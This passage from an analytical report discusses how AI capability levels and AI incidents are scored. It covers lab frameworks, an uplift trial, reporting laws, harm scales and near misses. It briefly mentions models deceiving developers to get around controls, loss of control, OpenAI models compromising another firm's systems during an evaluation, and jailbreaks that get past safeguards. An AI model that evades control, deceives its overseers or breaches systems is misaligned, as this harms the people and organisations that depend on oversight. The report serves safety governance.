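OpenAI's two definitions come from *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. The requirements for a High rating depend on the category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, a High rating in biology requires security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls. The critique also points out that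 OpenAI hadn't specified which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. Until it does, the framework requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches that level.

Google DeepMind added its lower level in April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) had already narrowed its Critical definitions to the threats that need the strictest handling, which left a gap below them. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* extends the standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-government groups.

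Anthropic's policy used to be the most ladder-like, with AI Safety Levels that each required a set of protections. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought every developer should do, and moved most of the rules linking capabilities to required protections into the second part. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies heavily on regular reports in which the company makes its case for how large the remaining risk is. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, gave the change a qualified welcome in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

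Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use the label "Critical", but for different levels of capability. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for biological and similar weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm. That is much closer to OpenAI's High level, which covers help for people with basic technical training, than to its Critical level, which covers helping experts create new threats or a model doing the work alone. Two companies could therefore report "High" and "Critical" for equally capable models, even if they agreed on what the models can do.

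Few of the thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify how much a model has to contribute to that harm. One of its tests for Critical capability in self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had a similar threshold of two years' progress in one year.

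Both of those numbers concern AI research, where a company can measure its own output. A test that requires several months of faster progress can't give much warning. The definitions for biology and cyberattacks, where a warning matters most to outsiders, depend instead on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly".

### Working through one trial

Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the results for 153 participants. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code. The result is a good test of how far careful evidence can determine a severity level.

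A score should specify the task and the actor, because "dangerous in biology" is too vague to score. Active Site's trial tested beginners on laboratory procedures. It didn't cover choosing a pathogen, obtaining materials, avoiding the police or spreading a disease, and the participants had no wish to hurt anyone. A scorer can therefore use it to draw a conclusion about only one stage of an attack by one kind of attacker. A model might add nothing at this stage but a great deal at another, or help a trained virologist more than a beginner.

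**The baseline.** The trial compared AI with no AI. A developer could instead compare its new model with models that are already public, as Anthropic does when it scores the capability gain from a jailbreak. The choice can decide the result. Suppose each of five successive models makes attackers 20% more successful than the one before. The fifth makes them 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as successful as they were with no AI. But if the developer sets its threshold at a doubling and compares each model only with the previous one, none of the five will reach it.

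OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. But a fixed baseline has the same drawback as it does for jailbreaks, since almost any good model will eventually exceed it. It seems best to measure both the gain over no AI, which shows how dangerous the technology as a whole has become, and the gain over public models, which shows what one company's restraint would achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic both make some allowance for what competitors do, but they make it in their rules about safeguards, not in how they measure capability.

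Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the whole set of core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. On this measure, AI could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people finished them. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing the data, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result. The trial found no significant difference, but this is far from showing that AI provided no gain.

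A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, but a determined attacker may get more out of the model. The trial's participants were new to both biology and using AI for it. By the time the results came out, newer models had replaced the ones in the trial.

Tests may greatly understate what a model can do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated that many cheap additions, such as better prompts and tools, raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few raised it more than a twentyfold increase would. Attackers can also try many times. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a hacking task, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

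A developer can better estimate what an attacker could do with a model by modifying it as an attacker would. Before OpenAI released the downloadable model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of OpenAI's High capability threshold. This is stronger evidence than the ordinary model failing a test. It still can't show what people will manage with tools that nobody has invented yet, which matters most for downloadable models.

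**Before and after safeguards.** Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate steps for assessing inherent risk (the risk without safeguards) and for mitigating it. A rough example shows why both steps are useful. Suppose 6.6 out of 100 beginners would succeed without AI, and unrestricted AI multiplies that by 1.4. About 2.6 more would then succeed, or about 0.26 more if safeguards keep nine in ten beginners from getting any help. The 1.4 is the ratio for single tasks, so this is only an illustration.

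In this example, the model and its safeguards changed the likelihood of an epidemic, but not how bad it would be. A "capability level" is therefore partly a likelihood score, much as a CJS level is. A safety team will need the figure for the model without safeguards when someone reports a universal jailbreak, because the increase could immediately return to 2.6. If a developer publishes only the lower figure, others can't tell how much depends on the safeguards holding.

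The remaining step is to choose a level, which the trial result doesn't determine. OpenAI's threshold for High in biology is "meaningful" help to a beginner, and scorers could disagree about whether a factor of 1.4 is meaningful or minor. A trial with ten times as many participants would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the threshold doesn't specify how large a factor counts as meaningful.

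### When a lab can't rule it out

Developers have mostly dealt with such doubts by applying the higher level. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model.

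One of Anthropic's tests, unlike most, had numerical thresholds. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic estimated from modelling that the risk would remain acceptable if the model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of five or more would add significant risk. The measured factor was 2.53, just inside the acceptable range. But if both averages were wrong by their full margins in opposite directions, it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, but even a much narrower range would include values above 2.8.

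The second case involved the top level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Under the framework, a Critical cyber model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model called GPT-6.2 Astra has since become publicly available. If it is the one OpenAI was testing in August, the doubt about a Critical capability didn't prevent a release.

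The main objection to this practice is that "High" can come to mean either that a model has the ability or that the test was too weak to tell. CVSS scores raise the same objection, because NVD analysts assume the worst when facts are missing. OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, both without definitive evidence. Once every new model from a leading lab is rated High, the label no longer distinguishes them. The problem is worse at the top of a scale. If tests prove that Astra's successor can do what OpenAI feared Astra might, OpenAI will have no higher level to give it.

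Adding safeguards as a precaution also weakens the case that developers make to others. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this when it replaced its old policy. Its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them. It had added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution also has less reason to pay for the slow, expensive study that would determine whether its model had passed the threshold.

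But many of the reasons inflated scores are harmful in software don't apply to AI models. In software, a needless Critical label takes an analyst away from a real emergency. Needlessly rating a model High mostly costs money and annoys users whose harmless questions the safeguards block. Those harms may be small compared with the possible loss. If stronger safeguards cost $50 million in lost business and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, they are worth having whenever the chance of that disaster is above 0.5%. No current test can show that the chance is lower. Safeguards also take months to build, so if a developer waits for proof that a model is dangerous, an attacker may misuse it first.

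As with single reports, a large enough possible loss would justify the top level for every model, so a precautionary rating needs some evidence that sets one model apart from others. Anthropic had such evidence in 2025, when it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but kept it at the lower level. People using Sonnet 4 in the planning test had shown only a 1.7-fold gain. The higher level was therefore still informative about Opus 4.

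A developer can reasonably apply the safeguards for High when it has not ruled out a dangerous capability. It could preserve most of the information that a plain "High" would lose by publishing the finding as "High, not ruled out", along with the study that would settle the question and a date for it. This is like recording a missing fact as "unknown" in a severity score. Governments could then treat a demonstrated capability as a reason for emergency measures and an unresolved one as a reason to fund the study.

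### Can anyone measure the thresholds?

Outside reviewers have mostly been unimpressed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up critique of a federal policy proposal, objects that the proposal relies on measurements that don't exist. There are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, cyber capability, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. The proposal would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, develop the methods later with the companies it is meant to measure.

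A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which grades developers on safety, found that companies usually fail to explain how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure, and had very low confidence that they would detect dangerous capabilities in time. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its low grades are not surprising. Anthropic's concession of much the same point about its own thresholds is more persuasive because the company has the opposite interest.

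The vagueness now matters for regulation too. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a law requires a developer to follow its own policy, and that policy depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, a regulator will find it hard to prove a violation.

### A common hazard scale

In November 2026 a US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), suggested that government bodies, instead of companies, set hazard levels for AI. The document names no author or organisation, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects. The standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and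 loss of control. Agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models during development, and would check whether each model's safeguards match its risk. A company that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

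A common scale would at least give "Critical" the same meaning at every company, and people who profit from a low level would no longer choose the level. Examiners with full access could also test models without their safeguards, which outside researchers can rarely do.

The proposal's weak point is its six-month deadline, which is long enough to write definitions but probably too short to develop tests for them. Active Site's trial took about eight months from its first participants to publication, and it covered one stage of one kind of attack. Real incidents won't make up for missing tests, since no AI incident has come near the upper levels of any sensible scale. The Institute for Security and Technology saw a similar danger in the plan it reviewed, which would have overridden state AI laws before the federal methods meant to replace them existed. The hazard-scale proposal doesn't call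 for overriding state laws, so the states' rules would still apply if its levels arrived late or turned out badly.

The proposal offers the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories as templates for its scale. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a site holds, which staff can weigh, but there is no equivalent physical quantity for an AI model's ability to help a terrorist.

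Biosafety levels are a closer match because they depend on expert judgement about how a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. The level also depends on the work being done. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance put routine testing of patient samples at level 2 and growing the virus at level 3. An AI scale could likewise put a model at a higher level when the developer's staff run it without safeguards than when the public uses it with them.

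## Scoring an AI incident or near miss

A capability level is a judgement about harm that might happen. After an incident, a scorer can often count the actual harm, such as deaths, money lost or accounts leaked. But the developer's own scale is no longer the only one that matters, because the law requires some incidents to be reported by a fixed deadline. Incidents are also still hard to score when they cause millions of tiny harms, or when they caused no harm but easily could have.

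### What the law makes reportable

The EU's AI Act calls an incident serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidance on reporting, quotes the list:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
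- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU AI Act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a clause quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary Code of Practice, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines in days.

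California's SB 53 uses a different term, "critical safety incident". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, there are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
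- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

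The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Formally in force, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
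| AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The New York date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The first row of the table is odd because the EU amended its timetable in July. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the chapter that defines high-risk systems does not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending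 the AI Act*, it does not apply to AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028, and no other chapter is delayed. Article 73 is in another chapter, so the duty to report took effect before the rules that determine who has it. Few companies are likely to report under it before the end of 2027.

The guidance, due in August 2025, is also late. The Commission hadn't published the final version when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in 2026.

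### One threshold or several

California's main threshold is all or nothing. A developer doesn't have to report an incident in which a criminal uses its model for an autonomous cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody, but it does have to report one in which a model escapes its control and someone breaks an arm as a result. The low threshold for loss of control makes sense because such incidents can warn of worse to come, but a $900 million attack can do the same.

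In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during an evaluation. California's law would have required a report only if the incident injured someone, caused over $1 billion in damage or involved the models deceiving OpenAI. The Code would have required one within five days if the breach counted as serious.

The EU has a much lower threshold, since a single death is enough, and its reporting deadline depends on the type of incident. A disrupted power grid must be reported within two days and a death within ten, although few people would call the death less severe. The deadlines seem closer to what this report calls priority than to severity, because a regulator can still limit the damage from a failing grid.

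A deadline also depends on when the reporting period starts. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and someone dies. The developer has good reason to suspect on 5 March that the two are linked, and confirms it on 25 March. In New York, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief", so the report is due on 8 March. Under the Code, which also covers reasonable suspicion, it is due around 15 March. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If that means confirming the link, the deadline is 9 April.

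California's law handles already available information better than Anthropic's jailbreak scale does. The law excludes the risk from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon by arguing that rival models would give the same help.

### The MIT harm scale

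The law mostly sorts incidents into reportable and not reportable. The main public example of a finer grading is MIT's AI Incident Tracker. It takes reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and uses a language model to score each incident in ten categories of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and human rights. Scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with 4 meaning severe. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that the scale builds on one from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and adds quantifiable criteria so that scores depend less on the scorer's impression.

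Scoring the categories separately avoids putting a price on a death, but it gives no overall score. The tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest score, so an incident with a 3 in one category ranks the same as one with a 3 in five.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident has ever scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. It also reports that toxic content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer incidents rated negligible each year.

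Both patterns are weak evidence of what happens in the world, because people choose what to submit. Somebody has to notice a harm, connect it to AI and report it. Few people would see pollution from a power station that supplies a data centre as an AI incident, so it rarely enters the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns of sampling bias and treats trends as only indicative.

Changes in what people report can also create an apparent trend in severity. Suppose there are 1,000 mild and 10 severe cases of toxic content every year. At first people submit 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones, so the database gains 100 mild cases and 9 severe ones, and 8% are severe. A few years later rude chatbot remarks are no longer news, and people submit only 1% of the mild cases. The database now gains 10 mild cases and 9 severe ones, so 47% are severe, even though the cases that occur are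 no more severe than before. A developer therefore can't use the tracker to estimate what share of its own reports should be urgent.

### Harm that accumulates

A scale that grades incidents one at a time can miss harm that is large only in total. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested this with a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response. A scorer asks eight questions in order:

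1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the scorer assesses them as a group.
5. What kinds of harm occurred, and does the severity reach 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
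7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident is escalated immediately if the answer to the third question is yes, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. It is also escalated immediately if its severity is 4 or 5 and the answer to the sixth question is yes. Less serious incidents that still reveal a wider risk lead to an alert, and the rest are discarded.

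Most of these rules come from other fields. The third question works like the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth borrows from DORA, an EU law on computer failures in finance, which makes banks add up incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and dropped some that might seem essential, including whether the attacker meant harm, because scorers can rarely tell in time.

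They then applied the framework to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The framework worked most clearly on a spying campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries.

Two of the five were cases of accumulated harm. In one, users of Grok, xAI's model, made sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3. In the other, people suffered psychological harm from talking to chatbots, though no single conversation stands out. The fourth question let the scorers assess the harm as a whole in both cases.

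This is good evidence that grouping matters, but the paper reports the severity scores inconsistently. It says that both cases reached the severe level once grouped, but also that neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's quantified descriptions, and that both scored 3 in several categories. The scorers must have used judgement beyond the written criteria. Besides grouping, a scale would therefore need a rule for cases that score 3 in several categories.

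The test also shows little about false alarms. Gomez and colleagues chose incidents that were already well known, so they could see whether the framework caught serious cases (its recall) but not how many ordinary ones it would flag in a normal month, which affects its precision.

The order of the questions can also exclude potentially serious cases. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed the framework's first question and never reached the one about weapons. An unconfirmed link between AI and a weapon seems worth a day of checking.

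### How the laws treat accumulated harm

Gomez and colleagues criticise both California's SB 53 and the AI Act for judging each incident separately. If the same fault in a model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate events, the deaths would not meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50, because the law counts harm from "a single incident".

The EU does better here than the criticism implies. A single death is reportable. The Code lets a developer put similar incidents in one report, and the final report must describe any related patterns, including data on near misses. For high-risk systems, the two-day deadline for a widespread infringement covers acts that are merely "likely to harm the collective interests of individuals". But the Code doesn't include that category, and its duty to describe patterns starts only when at least one incident is serious enough to report, so a large number of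 small harms could still go unreported.

The Code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day reporting deadline. This partly answers another criticism, that developers don't have to report stolen weights until someone is hurt.

### Tolerance-based monitoring

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue without a clear start or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis or mania. Counting this as a new incident every week would soon make the alerts meaningless, but not counting it would keep it out of incident reports.

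Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which they can never eliminate. They track their losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure the rate of each continuously, and set the change in each rate that triggers a report.

Large developers can detect smaller changes than small developers can. If 0.07% of 700 million weekly users show signs of a crisis, that is 490,000 people, and chance alone would move the figure by only about 700 either way. A rise of 1%, or 4,900 people, would almost certainly be real. A developer with 100,000 users would see about 70 cases a week, give or take eight. It could not tell a rise of 10% from chance, and could be confident only of a rise of a third or more. To detect smaller changes, small developers would have to pool their data or measure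 over months.

Even a real rise might not be caused by the model. The developer may have improved its detection software or gained more teenage users. The 0.07% figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since some of those people would have been ill anyway. Tracking changes in the rate partly solves this problem, because the baseline already includes those people.

But a baseline can also make a bad situation look normal. Suppose an alert is triggered only when the rate is more than 10% above the previous month's. If the rate grows by 1% a month, it never triggers an alert, yet it is 13% higher after a year and 82% higher after five. Such slow growth is plausible. An Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, cited by Gomez and colleagues, found that fewer than one in 1,000 had the potential to severely disempower the user, but that the share grew between late 2024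 and late 2025. A tolerance therefore needs a fixed starting point, and probably also an absolute limit on the rate.

Some patterns won't appear in any developer's data. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence agencies and journalists, not AI companies, discovered some state-run influence campaigns.

### Whether this is a reason for more alerts

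Accumulated harm is probably the best argument against cutting alerts too far. A tight rule helped the two-analyst team in the staffing example because it filtered out most minor reports, but those reports describe the harms that add up.

But the argument supports counting minor reports, which doesn't require an analyst to read them. Suppose the team closes 360 minor reports a month, and 20 of them usually concern the same kind of harm. If that number rises to 45 one month, the jump deserves one of the team's 40 investigations, because chance would rarely push the number above 35. Somebody does have to label each report by type of harm and likely cause before closing it, and some alarms will be false. If the team watches 100 types of harm, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, it will investigate about one false alarm a month.

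Regulators in California and New York must review every incident report that a developer files, but they can choose whether to read reports from the public. In the EU, national authorities have seven days to take measures after a report about a high-risk system. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could soon meet the Act's definition. They also wanted 100 people in the safety unit of the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

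If 15 companies each reported one incident a month, the AI Office would receive 180 reports a year, which 100 people could easily handle. They could even handle the extra reports that a lower threshold would bring. The office could not handle a separate report for each of 500,000 users every week, so a tolerance is the only practical option for standing harms. New York partly addresses growth in the number of reports by charging large developers for the cost of running its office. California must produce annual summaries of its reports from January 2027, which may provide better figures on volume.

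The case for fewer alerts is therefore much stronger for a developer that receives thousands of jailbreak reports than for a regulator that may receive a few hundred incident reports a year.

### Scoring near misses

Developers mostly don't have to report near misses. The Code calls for near-miss data only in connection with an actual serious incident. California generally requires reports only when an incident has caused real harm, and the main exception is its rule on deceptive models.

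Scoring a near miss by its actual harm puts it near the bottom of the scale, even when only luck prevented serious harm. Using potential harm instead crowds scores at the top again, because nearly any incident could have been a disaster.

The International Nuclear Event Scale counts near misses but limits how high they can score. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at 7, and Three Mile Island is at 5. Raters score each event on harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and failure of safety layers. The highest of the three scores is the event's level. An event that did no harm can score only on the safety layers, and that score can't go above 3. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. No radiation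 escaped, and the event was rated 3.

The cap keeps near misses visible without drawing attention away from real disasters. It suits a scale meant mainly to inform the public. It is too coarse for triage, because a near miss that could have killed thousands can get the same score of 3 as one that could have killed ten.

Aviation grades near misses by how close they came to an accident. When a plane strays onto a runway that another is using, the US aviation regulator rates the event from A, where the planes narrowly avoided a collision, to D, where there was no immediate danger. The number of passengers doesn't affect the grade. International rules also require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and US pilots who promptly report an honest mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The Code includes a weaker assurance, that a report is not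 an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

An AI developer could measure how close a near miss came to causing harm by counting the safeguards that failed. Suppose a model has three safeguards that fail independently, each one time in ten. An attack that gets past one had a 1% chance of getting past the other two, and an attack that gets past two had a 10% chance of getting past the third. Each failure therefore makes it ten times as likely that the attack would have got past all three. But AI safeguards often won't fail independently, because a jailbreak that gets past one classifier may well get past the next.

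It seems best to record the actual harm, the potential harm and what kept the potential harm from happening. Gomez and colleagues scored a case that shows why. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on a user's behalf. The table compares the Moltbook case with one from October, when AI agents probed Epoch AI's website. The Epoch AI scores are only illustrative.

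| Near miss | Actual harm | Potential harm | What prevented worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook database | 2–3 | 4–5 | As far as anyone knows, researchers found it before criminals did |
| Agents on Epoch AI's site | 1 | 2 | The site's defences kept private data out of reach |

The last column matters most for priority. Epoch AI's defences worked and will probably work again, while Moltbook was lucky.

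Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes going much further. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a safety argument explaining why the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. Ortega points out that US rules for nuclear power and aviation already treat near misses as incidents.

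The definition is attractive because the developer decides in advance what would prove its argument wrong. It could also produce a very large number of reports. If the argument includes the claim that safeguards stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, every successful jailbreak of that kind weakens the argument a little. A regulator would need to set a minimum threshold for reporting, such as events that would change the argument's conclusion.

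### The Grok images under a scale and two laws

The answers can differ widely, as the Grok case shows. Under the five-level scale's written criteria, the images fall below severe even when all of them are counted together.

Under California's law the score is effectively zero. Sexualised images don't fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because there was no weapon, loss of control, billion-dollar damage or deception by the model.

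The images probably counted as a serious incident under the Code, either as serious harm to mental health or as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting deadline for these is 15 days, the longest on the list. The developer would first have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that anyone can test this quickly. The duty to report already applied when the images appeared around the start of 2026. But the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

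| | Result |
|---|---|
| Five-level scale, one image | 2 or 3 |
| Five-level scale, all images together | 3 in several categories |
| California, SB 53 | Not reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably reportable within 15 days |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Escalate |

The same incident would be easier to classify today because a scorer can point to a specific rule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

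None of these systems gives extra weight to the fact that some of the images showed children. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the severity when victims are especially vulnerable. A yes-or-no question about children would be easy to add, and developers that already estimate their users' ages could answer part of it automatically.

The long deadline is also poorly suited to this kind of harm. At the peak rate of 6,700 images an hour, users would have made about 2.4 million in 15 days, compared with about 320,000 in two days.

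## Checking scorers against each other and scores against events

Two people can apply the same scale to the same report and choose different levels. A team can check how often this happens without waiting to see what harm follows, so this is a practical first test of any scale. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, because scorers can share a mistake.

### How consistently people score

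In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four software flaws each. The researchers focused on three of the eight CVSS questions. On scope (whether an attack can spread beyond the flawed component), answers split about 60 to 40 for all five flaws they compared.

Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, where it would run in the browser of anyone who visited. Under the official guidance, this attack counts as requiring action by the victim, who has to open the page, but only 58% of participants agreed. With everything else equal, a typical flaw of this kind scores 6.1 (Medium) if the victim has to act and 7.2 (High) if not.

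Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing an arbitrary answer to bring the score down to Low.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Since 27 went up and 24 went down, the participants were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient than before.

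Scoring is probably better in ordinary work than in the study by Wunder and colleagues, who deliberately chose questions that experts had found troublesome and had participants score alone. At work, 55% of participants said, colleagues always or often review their scores.

### Cohen's kappa

Two scorers who rate nearly everything Low will agree most of the time even if neither reads the reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

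kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the scorers would agree if they assigned levels at random, with each scorer using each level as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two scorers sort 100 reports into Critical and not Critical, and agree on 94 of them. The result depends heavily on how common Critical reports are:

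| | Each marks 50 Critical | Each marks 5 Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Critical | 47 | 2 |
| Only one says Critical | 6 | 6 |
| Neither says Critical | 47 | 92 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |

In the second column, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

Some researchers think kappa is too low when one answer dominates. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, kappa fell to zero on some tasks because one annotator gave the same answer every time. The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 would be 0.93 for the second column.

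The low kappa is more informative for triage, because the scorers agreed on only two of the eight reports that at least one of them called Critical. A team that cares mainly about rare, grave reports should publish that count next to whichever coefficient it prefers.

### Agreement on AI incidents

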